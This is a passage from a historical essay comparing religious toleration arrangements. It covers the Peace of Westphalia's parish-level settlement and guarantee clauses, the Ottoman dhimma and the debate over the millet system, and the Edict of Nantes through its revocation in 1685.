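The count is in a harder position than a Lutheran duke in 1555, who had to put up with the Mass only across the border. The count has to put up with it in his own villages, among people whose souls he thinks God has entrusted to him. In effect, the negotiators had divided the confessions by parish instead of by territory. This made subjects much more secure but left rulers with more to condemn in their own lands. By Forst's definition, the count may not be practising toleration, since he may put up with the Mass only because he has no lawful way to stop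 it.

### Bishoprics, offices and votes

Ferdinand I's ecclesiastical reservation had penalised only Catholic prelates who changed their religion. The new version in §15 applied the same penalty to Lutheran prelates and required their successors to be Lutheran. Combined with the baseline date, this protected the Lutheran "administrators" of northern Germany as well as the Catholic bishops of the south, so Protestants could accept the rule.

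The negotiators also settled disputes over several bishoprics by giving them away. Sweden received Bremen and Verden. Brandenburg received Halberstadt and Minden, with Magdeburg to follow. At Osnabrück, a Catholic bishop would alternate with a prince from the Protestant house of Brunswick-Lüneburg. These arrangements were made because the powers wanted compensation for the war and the Empire had church land to offer, not because of any religious principle.

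In the mixed cities, the old rule had protected both kinds of worship but left one side free to control the council. Under §3, four of these cities (Augsburg, Dinkelsbühl, Biberach and Ravensburg) had to divide council seats and other public offices equally between the two religions. The shares did not depend on population, so neither side could take over a city by growing faster.

The Catholic majority in the Diet had been able to outvote Protestants on the meaning of a treaty that was supposed to protect them. Under §52, the estates could settle religious disputes only by agreement between two groups, one Catholic and one Protestant. This procedure, called separate deliberation or *itio in partes*, also applied to "all other affairs in which the estates cannot be considered as one body", which could cover nearly anything. Schmidt observes that Protestants had only to stress the religious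 background of a dispute to escape the majority, so the rule could easily have brought the Diet to a standstill.

He finds that the estates used it very rarely. Usually they settled the issue first, or left it undecided because pressing it might have wrecked the constitution. Frederick the Great of Prussia tried to exploit confessional divisions in this way during the Seven Years' War, and historians still disagree about how far religion had returned to imperial politics by then.

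A mutual veto does not settle anything by itself. I think we can infer that it worked tolerably here because of the baseline date, since a deadlock over church property or worship left each side with what it had held in 1624. A veto was much more dangerous on matters without a default like this, such as war or taxation. The negotiators failed to agree on whether a majority could impose taxes and left that question to the next Diet.

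The treaty also rebalanced the courts. According to Schmidt, the emperor and the Catholic estates nominated 26 judges to the Imperial Chamber Court, and the Protestants nominated 24. Even the emperor's Aulic Council handled religious disputes in a similar way, though the emperor still appointed its members and Protestants continued to suspect it of bias.

Under §50, magistrates of both religions also had to forbid anyone to attack the Treaty of Passau, the Peace of Augsburg or the new treaty, in sermons, in print or even in private. Catholic jurists had long argued that a promise to heretics was not binding, and §50 was meant to silence them. The restriction is severe by modern standards, but it protected the settlement rather than any church's doctrines, so a Reformed minister could tell his congregation that the Mass was idolatry without attacking the treaty.

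### Who was left out, and who would enforce it

Article VII extended the rights of Catholics and Lutherans to "those who call themselves the Reformed". This ended the long argument about whether Calvinist princes held the Augsburg Confession. It also prevented rulers who switched between the Lutheran and Reformed confessions from making their subjects convert too. The same article forbade the Empire to accept or tolerate any religion other than these three.

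The emperor obtained a large exception for himself. Schmidt notes that the ruler could still choose the religion of the Habsburg lands, where Protestants had a claim to toleration only in Silesia and Lower Austria. Protestants in Bohemia, where the war had begun, had no such claim. Ferdinand III could therefore guarantee Protestant worship in other princes' territories while suppressing it in most of his own. The negotiators probably could not have avoided giving the Empire's strongest Catholic ruler the weakest obligations, since his family had fought for thirty years over these lands.

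Pope Innocent X rejected the treaties in a brief dated 26 November 1648, declaring void any terms that harmed the church. The negotiators had expected such a protest. Article V §1 already voided any objection from clergy or laymen, inside or outside the Empire, and Article XVII §3 ruled out appeals to canon law, agreements with popes and the edict of 1629. The Catholic princes who had signed the treaties kept the peace despite the pope's condemnation.

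Article XVII covers enforcement. Every party promised to defend the treaty against anyone, whatever his religion. Someone whose rights had been violated had to try friendly settlement or the courts first. If three years passed without a solution, all the other parties had to help him, and in the Latin text that help includes taking up arms. No estate could pursue its own claims by force.

As parties to the peace, France and Sweden became guarantors of the Empire's internal religious order. Steiger explains that because the peace was both a treaty between powers and a basic law of the Empire, the emperor and the Diet could not change its terms by themselves. A Catholic majority could not repeal the baseline date, even with the emperor's consent.

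The three-year wait gave courts and diplomats time to work and made it harder for a guarantor to turn a local quarrel into an invasion, but it was a long time for a congregation to be without a church. The guarantors also had their own interests. Schmidt points out that Louis XIV of France liked to mention the guarantee in negotiations but never formally invoked it, because he would have needed the agreement of Sweden and the emperor, who was also a guarantor. Louis was also attacking the Empire for much of this period, so he was not a convincing protector of its laws.

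Schmidt's more general claim, that the clause did not lead foreign powers to intervene, is too strong. In 1707 Charles XII of Sweden, who had an army in Saxony, appealed to the rights the treaty had given the Protestants of Silesia and made Emperor Joseph I promise to return more than a hundred churches to them. Fifty years later France and Sweden cited their role as the treaty's guarantors when they joined the war against Prussia, a Protestant power. Charles did enforce the treaty, but the guarantee looks more like an excuse in the war against Prussia.

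A review of *Towards a Westphalia for the Middle East*, a book that takes 1648 as a model for peacemaking, credits the guarantee with deterring violations. That may well be true, but deterrence is difficult to observe, and princes had other reasons to avoid another war. In *The Mutual Guarantee of the Peace of Westphalia*, Milton (2020) traces the clause's role in diplomacy until the late eighteenth century and examines how shifts in power changed its meaning. A guarantor whose army had withdrawn was much less effective than Charles XII was in 1707.

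### Why it did not create sovereign states

Many readers will associate the Peace of Westphalia with the birth of the modern system of states in 1648. Oxford University Press' *The non-Westphalian peace* (2014) calls this idea a commonplace among students of law and international relations. On this view, the treaties established that each state is master in its own territory and that its internal affairs concern nobody else. Shine's *Treaties and Turning Points* (2016) traces the idea's persistence to an article Leo Gross published in 1948, on the treaties' three-hundredth anniversary.

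Andreas Osiander made the best-known case against this view in *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth* (2001). He argued that the treaties did not proclaim state sovereignty and that later writers projected a modern idea back onto them. The treaty text supports him. Article VIII confirmed rights that the estates already possessed, and it allowed them to make alliances only if these were not directed against the emperor, the Empire or the peace. Schmidt adds that the emperor consistently refused to concede sovereignty to the princes, who remained subject to imperial laws and courts.

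The religious clauses are especially hard to reconcile with the myth that Westphalia established non-interference. A prince had to allow the Mass in villages where it had been celebrated in 1624, and he could face Swedish intervention if he refused. Duck of Minerva's *The Myth of Westphalia* points out that the treaties reduced the religious authority princes had held since the Peace of Augsburg in 1555. Augsburg fits the popular idea of "Westphalian" non-interference better, because it banned rulers from protecting another ruler's subjects.

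The error matters to anyone using these precedents, because people sometimes cite 1648 as evidence that rivals can have peace if each is left alone in its own territory. The Empire had tried something close to that for sixty years, and the negotiators at Osnabrück responded by allowing outsiders to intervene.

### Saxony, the Palatinate and Salzburg

Elector Frederick Augustus I of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 so he could be elected king of Poland. Saxony was Luther's home and led the Protestant group in the Diet. Under the old rules, his subjects would have had good reason to fear that they would have to convert too. In the sixteenth century, the people of the Palatinate went from Catholic to Lutheran, Reformed, Lutheran and Reformed again within thirty years, as one elector succeeded another.

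Elector Frederick Augustus's conversion to Catholicism changed almost nothing in Saxony. He assured his subjects that their church would stay Lutheran, and it did. Milton (2016) notes in *The Early Eighteenth-Century German Confessional Crisis* that Saxony even kept the directorate of the Protestant group, so a Catholic prince's government still presided over the defence of Protestant rights. The baseline date deserves some of the credit, but this was not a hard test of it, because Frederick Augustus had converted to gain a crown, not out of zeal, and he needed taxes from a Lutheran nobility he did not want to provoke.

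When the Palatinate's Protestant ruling line died out in 1685, the Catholic house of Pfalz-Neuburg inherited the territory. Reformation Cities describes how the new rulers brought in the Jesuits and opened Reformed churches to Catholic worship. In the Treaty of Rijswijk of 1697, France, a guarantor of the Peace of Westphalia, secured a clause that preserved Catholic worship in places its troops had held. The clause in effect set a later baseline for those places, even though the terms of the Peace were supposed to be unchangeable.

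The crisis came in 1719, when Elector Karl Philipp banned the Heidelberg Catechism, partly because its eightieth question calls the Mass an accursed idolatry (Thompson 2006, *The Palatinate crisis and its aftermath, 1719–1724*). A harsher gloss in the edition read "the law is from God but the Mass is from the Devil". The book also bore the elector's own coat of arms, which added to the insult.

The elector also wanted the whole Church of the Holy Spirit in Heidelberg. Catholics used the choir and the Reformed used the nave, with a wall between them. He complained that the choir was too small and that he could reach his relatives' tombs only through the Protestant part. His government gave the Reformed a week to leave. On 4 September Catholics knocked down the wall and took over the building.

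The Reformed church council wrote to Protestant rulers for help. George I, who was king of Great Britain and elector of Hanover, sent an envoy to Heidelberg. The Protestant estates then retaliated against Catholics in their own lands, and Milton cites a report from November 1719 that Prussia had closed the Catholic church at Minden. Hanover and Hesse-Kassel took similar steps. The next year the Elector Palatine gave way. He returned the nave to the Reformed, rebuilt the wall, and moved his residence to Mannheim in disgust.

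Milton reads the affair as an example of "juridification", meaning that people fought out their religious conflicts through legal, political and diplomatic procedures. This seems right but incomplete. The quarrel at Donauwörth had ended in a military occupation, whereas the seizure of a major church in 1719 led to petitions, envoys and reprisals, and the elector eventually backed down. The Protestants could also name exactly what they wanted restored, which made it easier for him to give it back.

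But the method was ugly, because the Catholics of Minden had done nothing to anyone in Heidelberg and the treaty was supposed to protect them too. Prussia answered one violation with another because this was quicker than a lawsuit. It worked because every large territory contained, or bordered on, people whom the other side cared about. Religious minorities were in effect hostages, which gave a ruler a strong reason to treat his own minority decently, as long as somebody powerful was willing to hurt his co-religionists if he did not.

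Less famous victims had to wait. Milton's sources include a list of grievances that the Protestants of Nassau-Siegen, a small territory with a Catholic prince, presented at Regensburg in February 1707. The Protestant estates sent the emperor a formal letter on their behalf nearly three years later, in December 1709, and complaints from the territory's Reformed subjects were still arriving after 1715.

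The Protestants of Salzburg did worse. Salzburg was a Catholic prince-archbishopric, and the Lutherans in its mountain valleys had kept their faith mostly in secret. Because they had no recognised worship in 1624, they had only the weaker rights of dissenters. When Archbishop Leopold Anton von Firmian began to pressure them, they appealed to the Protestant estates at Regensburg, and in the summer of 1731 about 19,000 or 20,000 people declared themselves Protestant to his officials.

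On 31 October 1731 Firmian ordered them out. Servants and labourers without land had eight days to leave, with winter coming, and landowners had up to three months. The treaty would have given them three years. Firmian argued that they were rebels and so had no claim to the protection owed to peaceful dissenters. After Protestant governments protested, he extended the deadline for landowners until the spring, but the expulsion went ahead. Around 20,000 people left in 1731 and 1732. Most went to East Prussia, where King Frederick William I had offered them land.

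The expulsion itself was probably lawful, but its haste was not, unless one accepts that a whole population had rebelled. A prince could break the treaty by classifying the people it protected as criminals. It also helped Firmian that Frederick William, the most powerful Protestant ruler in Germany, was glad to have the refugees as settlers, because plague had emptied much of East Prussia twenty years earlier. He had closed a church to get the Reformed of Heidelberg their nave back, but in this case he mostly made sure the refugees arrived safely.

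None of these disputes led to a war between the confessions. Steiger judges that the treaty's institutions kept peace within the Empire for almost a century, and when general war returned to Germany in 1740, the parties were fighting mainly over the Habsburg inheritance. The record is less comforting for ordinary people. Christenson (2012), in *Liberty of the Exercise of Religion in the Peace of Westphalia*, cites Benjamin Kaplan's finding that sectarian violence inside European states increased between 1550 and 1750. That finding covers far more than Germany and includes the century before the treaty, so it cannot count directly against the Peace of Westphalia, but it is a reason not to measure toleration by the absence of war between princes.

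### A secular constitution?

Straumann (2007), in *The Peace of Westphalia (1648) as a Secular Constitution*, reads the treaty much more ambitiously. He argues that it solved the problem of deep religious disagreement by imposing "proto-liberal" religious liberties on the imperial estates. In his account, subjects owed their rulers only secular duties, and a secular procedure for religious disputes kept religious reasoning out of the courts. He calls the settlement a very successful constitutional experiment.

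His point about the courts is good. A judge deciding who owned the nave in Heidelberg did not need a view on the Mass, and it would not have helped a lawyer to argue that heretics can own nothing. The civil rights in §35 also fit his account, since they kept a man's standing in his guild from depending on his religion.

The men who wrote the treaty called it a Christian peace and did not think they were founding a secular order. They hoped that God would one day reunite the churches, and they banned every religion except their own three. The Immanent Frame's *Law and truth in the German religious constitution* (2017) allows the word "secular" only in the limited sense that public law covered several rival religions without choosing between them, while each still claimed absolute truth. A book quoted by the Theopolis Institute goes further and describes 1648 as an attempt to freeze the confessions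 in place, which renewed a Christian commonwealth instead of replacing it. Milton reports that historians no longer see the settlement as the beginning of a secular period.

These critics are mostly right about the purpose and Straumann about the procedure, so they disagree less than it seems. I think the bigger problem with his reading is the word "liberal". The treaty's strongest rights belonged to congregations that happened to have a church in 1624. An individual who changed his mind afterwards, the case liberals care about most, could be made to leave home. Liberty of conscience did little to protect the Salzburgers from a ruler determined to be rid of them.

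Equal rights also did not make the confessions think better of each other. The historian Étienne François studied migration, marriage and population growth among German Catholics and Lutherans and, according to a summary in First Things, found that they formed separate societies within one society. They shared cities and councils for generations but continued to marry within their own confession. People had absorbed the boundary so thoroughly that it no longer depended much on the institutions that had created it.

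## What happened where one ruler granted toleration to the weaker side?

The German treaties were bargains between princes who could go to war if the bargain failed. Christians and Jews in the Ottoman Empire had no army and no seat in a Diet, and they lived on terms the sultan granted. French Protestants, or Huguenots, were stronger at first. They had troops and fortified towns when King Henry IV issued the Edict of Nantes in 1598, but the edict was still a royal grant, and Henry's son took the towns away. Both arrangements fit what Forst calls the permission conception of toleration, and Mahoney's *Liberalism and Toleration* uses the Ottoman one as an example.

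### Protected status and its price

The Ottoman dynasty arose around 1300 in what is now north-western Turkey and in 1453 captured Constantinople, the seat of the senior Orthodox patriarch. The historian Benjamin Braude stresses in *Christians and Jews in the Ottoman Empire* (2014) that until roughly the early sixteenth century a Muslim minority ruled a Christian majority. Converting so many people by force would have been dangerous, and Islamic law offered the sultans an alternative in the *dhimma*, a pact several centuries older than the empire. Under it, a Muslim ruler protected certain non-Muslims and let them practise their religion on fixed conditions.

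Muslims had a theological reason to treat Jews and Christians differently from pagans. They believed that Moses and Jesus had received the same revelation as Muhammad and that careless followers had garbled it. A Muslim could therefore condemn what Christians taught while granting that it came from a true revelation. Polytheists, in theory, had to choose between conversion and death, but Muslim rulers rarely enforced this against the huge Zoroastrian and Hindu populations they conquered. Braude describes how they stretched the category of Sabians, a mysterious people whom the Quran lists among the protected, to cover almost anyone they needed to spare.

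In return for protection, non-Muslim heads of household paid a poll tax, the *jizya*, and non-Muslim merchants paid higher customs duties. Communities could repair old churches and synagogues but needed special permission to build new ones, which had to be lower than the mosques. The rules banned church bells and public processions, required distinctive clothing, and barred Christians and Jews from owning Muslim slaves. Islamic courts restricted their testimony, especially against Muslims. Jürgens, Pasture and colleagues observe in *Reports on historical peace treaties and agreements* (2022) that some of these rules explicitly aimed to humiliate.

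A Christian could become a Muslim at any time, but classical Islamic law made leaving Islam punishable by death, even for a convert who changed his mind. Non-Muslims could not preach to Muslims.

The harshest burden fell on Orthodox families, mainly in the Balkans. Under a levy, Ottoman officials periodically seized some of their sons, raised them as Muslims and trained them as soldiers or administrators, although the Quran forbids forced conversion. A few of these boys became very powerful. Jürgens and colleagues describe two sixteenth-century brothers, one of whom, Sokollu Mehmed Pasha, entered the sultan's service this way and rose to be grand vizier, the head of the government. He helped to restore the Serbian patriarchate of Peć, and his brother Makarije became its first head. Because the levy could lead to careers like Sokollu's, Bosnians who had converted to Islam even asked to remain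 subject to it.

How strictly officials applied the rules depended on the sultan. When Spain expelled its Jews in 1492, Bayezid II sent ships to help them and ordered his governors to receive them kindly, but he did not let them open new synagogues, which his successor, Selim I, allowed. In 1660, after a fire destroyed much of Istanbul, the government of Mehmed IV stopped Jews from returning to a burnt quarter near the harbour and built a mosque there. Jürgens and colleagues still judge that Jews were far better off under the Ottomans than in Christian Europe at the time, and that mass forced conversion was exceptional.

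### What the communities ran

Within these limits, each community had its own courts and handled marriage, divorce, inheritance, schooling and charity. Local leaders often divided the community's tax bill among its households. None of this required a separate territory, so neighbours on the same street could marry under different laws. *The Ottoman Millet System*, by the historical sociologist Karen Barkey and a co-author, discusses the arrangement as a form of non-territorial autonomy and traces it to ad hoc negotiations between the rulers and the heads of religious communities. A millet here means a non-Muslim community that ran many of its own legal and religious affairs.

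The clergy acted as intermediaries. A patriarch or bishop needed a charter from the sultan, which confirmed his authority over his flock and his right to collect church dues. Ottoman officers backed him if people refused to pay, and in return he had to keep his people loyal. Braude gives two reasons why the sultans relied on churchmen. Religious institutions were often the only ones that survived a conquest, and the Orthodox church was unlikely to help a new crusade because its members remembered that Catholic crusaders had taken Constantinople in 1204. The Orthodox and Catholic churches condemned each other, which made the Orthodox church useful to a Muslim ruler. Mehmed II, who captured the city in 1453, chose a patriarch known for opposing closer ties with Rome.

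The patriarch's position was dangerous. Cyril Lucaris, a patriarch of Constantinople with Calvinist sympathies, lost and regained his office several times as rival factions and European ambassadors bid for the Ottoman government's favour. In 1638 the sultan had him strangled, after enemies accused him of inciting the Cossacks.

Ottoman policy also protected Christians from one another. Braude argues that Muslim rulers generally upheld the status quo they found, which stopped any one church from suppressing its rivals. He calls the result a "theological deep freeze". More varieties of Christianity survived in Egypt, Syria and Mesopotamia than in most of Christian Europe. The 1624 baseline in Germany had a similar effect, although the German estates had agreed on their baseline and a conqueror imposed the Ottoman one. Ottoman policy did not stop the number of Christians from shrinking over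 the centuries.

### Choosing a court

Ottoman towns had an Islamic court under a judge called a *qadi*. Lawsuits between Muslims and non-Muslims belonged there, but Christians and Jews also took disputes among themselves to the qadi, even over divorce and inheritance. Braude concludes that these "so-called Muslim courts" served everyone in practice.

A hypothetical inheritance shows why someone might go to the qadi. A Jewish widower in Salonica dies without a will, leaving a son, a daughter and 900 gold coins. Under rabbinic law the son inherits everything, though the estate owes the daughter maintenance and a dowry. Under Islamic law a son takes twice a daughter's share, according to *Land inheritance between Ottoman law and Islamic law* from Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta. The qadi would therefore give the son 600 coins and the daughter 300, so she gains by going to him unless her dowry would have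 been worth more.

If the family is Greek Orthodox, the son is the one who would gain from Islamic law. The church courts drew on Byzantine law, which divides the estate equally, so each child gets 450 coins. Under Islamic law, the son would get 150 more.

One heir could generally bring the case to the qadi, even if the other objected. Rabbis and bishops tried to prevent this by threatening excommunication, which could deprive a merchant of his customers as well as his place in the congregation. But too harsh a threat might drive him to convert to Islam, so communal judges also had to compete with the qadi. In *The Economic Ascent of the Middle East's Religious Minorities*, the economist Timur Kuran (2004) argues that non-Muslims tended to choose Islamic law for important financial and commercial matters until the late eighteenth century, and that this led their own courts to copy Islamic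 practice.

*Legal Plurality in Family Law*, by Yavuzer, finds that the people who took advantage of having two court systems in seventeenth-century Istanbul were predominantly men. Greek Orthodox women were the main users of the patriarch's court, partly because its rulings in some divorce cases were more favourable to them. This is evidence against the idea that the choice of courts mostly helped women escape patriarchal clergy. It is hard to say how far other cities followed this pattern. Braude warns that the records of non-Muslim tribunals are too sparse to establish which kind of court people preferred overall.

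Muslims had no such choice. In the Berkley Center's *Islamic Roots of the Middle East's Trust Deficit*, Kuran argues that this restriction, together with the limits on non-Muslim testimony, eventually harmed the people it was meant to favour. Because Muslims could break contracts with non-Muslims more easily, they got into the habit of breaking them, which also made trade among Muslims more expensive. This claim about habits passed down over centuries is much harder to test than the claim about which courts people used.

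### A system invented later

Older histories describe a much tidier system, in which Mehmed II granted autonomy to a Greek, an Armenian and a Jewish millet in 1453. In their account, the patriarchs and the chief rabbi in the capital then governed all their co-religionists across the empire, collected their poll tax, and acted as their intermediaries with the state.

Braude's encyclopedia article *Millet System* rejects most of this. No Ottoman source from the time confirms it, and the Christian and Jewish chronicles behind it date from centuries later. Jewish communities had no hierarchy with a single head, the patriarch of Constantinople was only first among equals, and competing centres divided the Armenian church. Clerics in the capital sometimes claimed authority over the whole empire but rarely managed to exercise it. Ottoman officials did not use the word *millet* consistently for these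 communities. Braude concludes that the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries had a good deal of local autonomy but "neither millets nor a millet system". Nineteenth-century reformers largely created the uniform system that people later projected onto the past.

The story was useful to the people who told it, since a patriarch who could trace his powers to the conqueror of Constantinople had a stronger claim than one who relied on local custom. It can still mislead anyone looking for a model to copy, because the arrangements that worked for several centuries were local and varied, with no standard set of group rights.

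Barkey explains why the patchwork suited the state. In *Outline for a Discussion on Toleration* (2015), she defines toleration as "more or less absence of persecution", which need not include welcoming anyone as a full member of society. A passage from her book, quoted in Law and Religion Forum's *Getting Out of Our Grooves* (2012), calls Ottoman toleration "a means of rule". Suleiman the Magnificent (reigned 1520–1566) supposedly compared his empire's religions to flowers of different colours in a garden. He also defended toleration on more practical grounds, saying that interfering with people's worship would provoke uprisings and ruin his state.

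Taxes gave rulers another reason to tolerate Christians. A Christian who became a Muslim stopped paying the poll tax, so each conversion reduced the treasury's income. The tax also pushed poor families towards conversion, so overall it could have made the Christian minority larger or smaller. But it gave a ruler who thought Christianity false a financial interest in having Christian subjects, and he had no comparable interest in having Muslim subjects whose beliefs he disliked.

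### The people the pact did not cover

The dhimma protected members of other religions but not rival Muslim groups. In the early sixteenth century, many Turkish villagers and nomads in Anatolia revered Shah Ismail, founder of the Safavid dynasty, who was imposing Shia Islam on Iran. The Ottomans, who were Sunni, called these people Kizilbash, or "red heads", after their headgear. Ottoman jurists declared them heretics and ruled that killing them was lawful. Before marching against Ismail in 1514, Sultan Selim I had his officials hunt them down. Chroniclers put the number killed or imprisoned at 40,000, but many historians doubt that figure.

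This same Selim let Jewish refugees open synagogues. He had a military reason to treat the Kizilbash differently, since they supported an enemy on his border. They also could not buy safety with the poll tax, because they were legally Muslims. The dhimma did not protect Sunnis from Safavid persecution in Iran either, and Braude thinks this helps explain how a Shia minority converted the whole country.

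The political philosopher Will Kymlicka's main objection to the Ottoman model, in *Two Models of Pluralism and Tolerance*, is that it did not protect dissent within religious groups. John Rawls thought that people had learned from Europe's religious wars to respect individual freedom of conscience. Kymlicka replies that they learned only that religions must coexist. The Ottomans achieved this by giving rights to groups, and each group remained free to punish its own heretics. He calls the result "a federation of theocracies". He prefers the liberal model because he thinks people have a basic interest in being able to question and change the way of life they inherited. Someone who values toleration only for keeping the peace cannot use that argument, so in Kymlicka's view Rawls needed to defend autonomy openly.

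His history relies on the older account, in which three officially recognised millets lasted from 1456 to the First World War. Braude's findings suggest that the theocracies were less closed than that. A woman unhappy with her bishop's ruling could go to the qadi, and lay leaders often had more say than the clergy. But access to another court did not amount to freedom of conscience. A Jew who doubted the rabbis could get an Islamic judgment about his father's house, but he could not found a new kind of Judaism and expect the state to protect it. If he wanted to leave Judaism altogether, the easiest way was to convert to Islam, and he could never go back. A Muslim who doubted was worse off, because he had no other court and could not lawfully leave Islam. So the objection still holds under the better history, and it applies most strongly to the ruling community.

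### Equality, protectors and nations

From the late seventeenth century the Ottoman Empire began to lose wars, and European states took an interest in its Christians. Austria claimed to protect Catholics in the Balkans, France claimed to protect those in Syria and Lebanon, and Russia claimed to protect the much larger Orthodox population. Britain had few fellow Protestants there, so it supported their small communities and sometimes the Jews. Braude notes that protection was often the first stage of invasion and annexation, so Ottoman officials had good reason to see a petition to a foreign consul as a threat.

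Individuals could also acquire foreign protection. Marginal Revolution's *Cihan Artunç is studying legal pluralism in the Ottoman Empire* (2014) reproduces the economist's account of how, in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, some non-Muslims spent heavily to come under European law. They came to control most of the empire's trade, at the expense of Muslim and European merchants. Choice of court, which had earlier let Christians use the Muslims' law, now gave some of them a law that their Muslim competitors could not use.

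The Greek revolt of 1821 showed how little an intermediary could do once both sides had stopped trusting him. Patriarch Gregory V excommunicated the rebels, as the Ottoman government demanded, but the government still held him responsible for the revolt and hanged him from the gate of the patriarchate on Easter Sunday.

After the revolt, Ottoman reformers tried to win the loyalty of non-Muslims by offering them equality. A decree of 1839 promised all subjects security of life and property. In 1844, under British pressure, the sultan promised to stop executing converts to Islam who returned to Christianity. The Reform Decree of 1856, issued under British and French pressure at the end of the Crimean War, promised equal access to schools and public office. The government also ended the poll tax, but it introduced a charge for exemption from military service, which much the same people paid.

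Equality upset both Muslims and non-Muslims. The statesman Ahmed Cevdet recorded Muslims complaining that they had lost a right their ancestors had won with blood. He also heard Greeks say that they had been content with the supremacy of Islam but objected to being put on a level with Jews. Meanwhile the reforms made the millets more rigid. European powers wanted recognition for their own converts, so the government created new millets, including a Catholic one in 1831 and a Protestant one in 1850. The 1856 decree also obliged the older communities to give laymen more power at the clergy's expense. Reformers hoped this would encourage a shared Ottoman patriotism, but according to Braude, lay leaders used the new institutions to campaign for their own communities, which they increasingly saw as future nations.

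### 1860 and the destruction of the Armenians

In Mount Lebanon the tension led to war in the spring of 1860 between the Maronites, a Catholic church with its own eastern rites, and the Druze, whose religion had grown out of Shia Islam. The Druze won within weeks and killed thousands of Christians. In July a crowd in Damascus attacked the main Christian quarter and killed several thousand more. Some Muslims sheltered their Christian neighbours, and the exiled Algerian leader Abd el-Kader saved a great many people. The sultan's envoy later had more than a hundred people executed for the Damascus massacre, including the governor of the province. France landed troops, and in 1861 the European powers and the sultan agreed that a Christian from outside Lebanon would govern Mount Lebanon, advised by a council with seats for each sect.

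Historians disagree about how far religion explains the violence. Some emphasise Muslim anger at the new equality. Others emphasise money and land, noting that the trouble in Lebanon began in 1858 when Maronite peasants rebelled against Maronite landlords, and that the Damascus crowd mostly spared the poorer Christians of the city's Midan district. Ussama Makdisi argues that sectarian politics was new, because reform and European intervention had made religious identity the main route to power. Hatred of Christianity alone does not easily explain why the rioters mostly spared the Midan Christians, but they still chose their victims by religion.

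The Armenians suffered much worse. In the 1878 Treaty of Berlin, the European powers obtained a promise of reforms to protect them in the eastern provinces, but did little to enforce it. Massacres between 1894 and 1896 killed 100,000 to 300,000 people by most estimates. In 1914 the Ottoman government accepted two foreign inspectors for the region under Russian pressure, but it dropped the plan after entering the First World War. From the spring of 1915, the ruling Committee of Union and Progress deported the Armenians of Anatolia towards the Syrian desert. Massacre, hunger and disease killed between 600,000 and 1.5 million people. Most historians call this a genocide, but the Turkish state rejects the term.

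Historians disagree about when and why Ottoman leaders decided on the Armenian genocide. Vahakn Dadrian thought the crime was prepared long in advance and had roots in the inferior status of non-Muslims. Ronald Suny thinks the leaders decided during the First World War, when they had just lost nearly all the empire's European lands and had convinced themselves that the Armenians would help Russia take the east. Benny Morris and Dror Ze'evi see the genocide as part of a thirty-year campaign against Christians under three successive regimes.

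The same disagreement affects how people judge the earlier toleration. Braude reports two popular views, one nostalgic for Ottoman stability and one that blames Ottoman policy for the later conflicts. He describes forced Turkification as an act of desperation that rejected most of the Ottoman past. Barkey, in *Osmanlı'da Farklılıkların Yönetimini Yeniden Düşünmek*, likewise thinks the empire abandoned its older practice in its last years, and she says the massacres permanently damaged its reputation for tolerance. They are probably right that the men of 1915 were nationalists who no longer wanted a diverse empire. But the older practice had depended on the state finding its minorities useful, so when a government decided that the Armenians were dangerous, they could turn only to foreign protectors, whose attention had helped make them seem dangerous.

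### The Edict of Nantes

France had eight civil wars over religion between 1562 and 1598. Henry of Navarre led the Huguenots for much of that time, inherited the throne in 1589, and became a Catholic in 1593 to secure it. The Huguenots feared that he would abandon them, while many Catholics doubted that his conversion was sincere. He tried to satisfy both groups with the Edict of Nantes.

Huguenots could live anywhere in France without having to act against their conscience. They could hold services only where they had done so in 1596 and up to the end of August 1597, in two further places in each district, and on the estates of Protestant nobles with the right kind of jurisdiction. They could not hold services in Paris or at the royal court. Catholics regained the right to say Mass everywhere, including in towns where Huguenots had banned it. Huguenots had to pay tithes to the Catholic Church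 and observe its holidays, but they could hold public office and use schools and hospitals.

The Huguenots did not trust the ordinary courts, whose Catholic judges had resisted every earlier edict, so Henry gave them special chambers. In the south, equal numbers of Catholic and Protestant judges heard cases involving Huguenots, but the chamber in Paris was overwhelmingly Catholic.

The strongest protection was military. Henry let the Huguenots keep the towns they held in August 1597 and promised 180,000 écus a year for their garrisons. He granted this for only eight years, in a separate warrant that the high courts never registered as law. The edict was "perpetual and irrevocable", but the means of defending it depended on the king renewing a personal promise. Henry probably could not have obtained more from the Catholic judges, who took until 1599 to register the edict even in Paris.

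Kymlicka compares the edict's rules about where Protestants could build churches with the Ottoman ones. He writes that "licensed coexistence" of this kind gradually evolved into individual freedom of conscience in the West. He leaves out a century in which Protestant worship was a crime in France.

### From garrisons to dragoons

The crown renewed the warrant after the first eight years, but the garrisons worried both sides. Catholics saw them as a state within the state, while Huguenots saw them as their only real security. Some Huguenot leaders used them to rebel when Louis XIII marched into Béarn in 1620 and restored Catholic church property there. War broke out three times in the following decade. In 1627 royal troops besieged La Rochelle, the strongest Huguenot port. An English fleet failed to relieve it, and most of its people had died of hunger and disease by the time it surrendered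 in October 1628.

The Peace of Alès of 1629 was openly a royal pardon rather than a treaty between equals. Louis XIII confirmed the Huguenots' worship, their civil rights and the mixed courts, but he took away their garrisons and political assemblies. For about thirty years this worked reasonably well. The Huguenots stayed loyal during the mid-century revolts, and in 1652 the young Louis XIV publicly thanked them. Losing the garrisons did not lead straight to persecution, but it left the Huguenots with no way to resist if a king ever chose to persecute them.

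Louis XIV began by enforcing the edict as narrowly as he could. In the 1660s he sent pairs of commissioners, one Catholic and one Protestant, to check whether each congregation could prove with documents that it had worshipped in the same place in 1596 and 1597. When the two disagreed, the royal council decided, usually against the Huguenots, and officials demolished hundreds of churches. Louis was now using the baseline date that had protected the Huguenots as grounds for closing their churches. By 1679 he had abolished the mixed courts. Two years later he allowed children to convert to Catholicism at the age of seven, against their parents' wishes.

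That same year an official in Poitou began lodging dragoons in Huguenot homes, where the soldiers could behave as badly as they liked until the family converted. In 1685 the army spread the method across the south, and whole towns gave in within days.

In October 1685 Louis revoked the Edict of Nantes. His Edict of Fontainebleau said that most Huguenots had become Catholics, so the old law no longer served any purpose. He banned Protestant worship and ordered the remaining churches demolished. Pastors who refused to convert had fifteen days to leave the country. Lay people were forbidden to leave, and the penalty was the galleys for men and prison for women. Perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 escaped anyway, mostly to the Dutch Republic, England, Switzerland and the German states.

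Louis banned lay Protestants from leaving because he wanted religious uniformity without losing people. They paid taxes and practised valuable trades, and he could hope that their children would grow up Catholic. Pastors kept their congregations Protestant, so he was better off without them. A German ruler who wanted only religious uniformity could get it by letting dissenters go.

### What the weaker side could do

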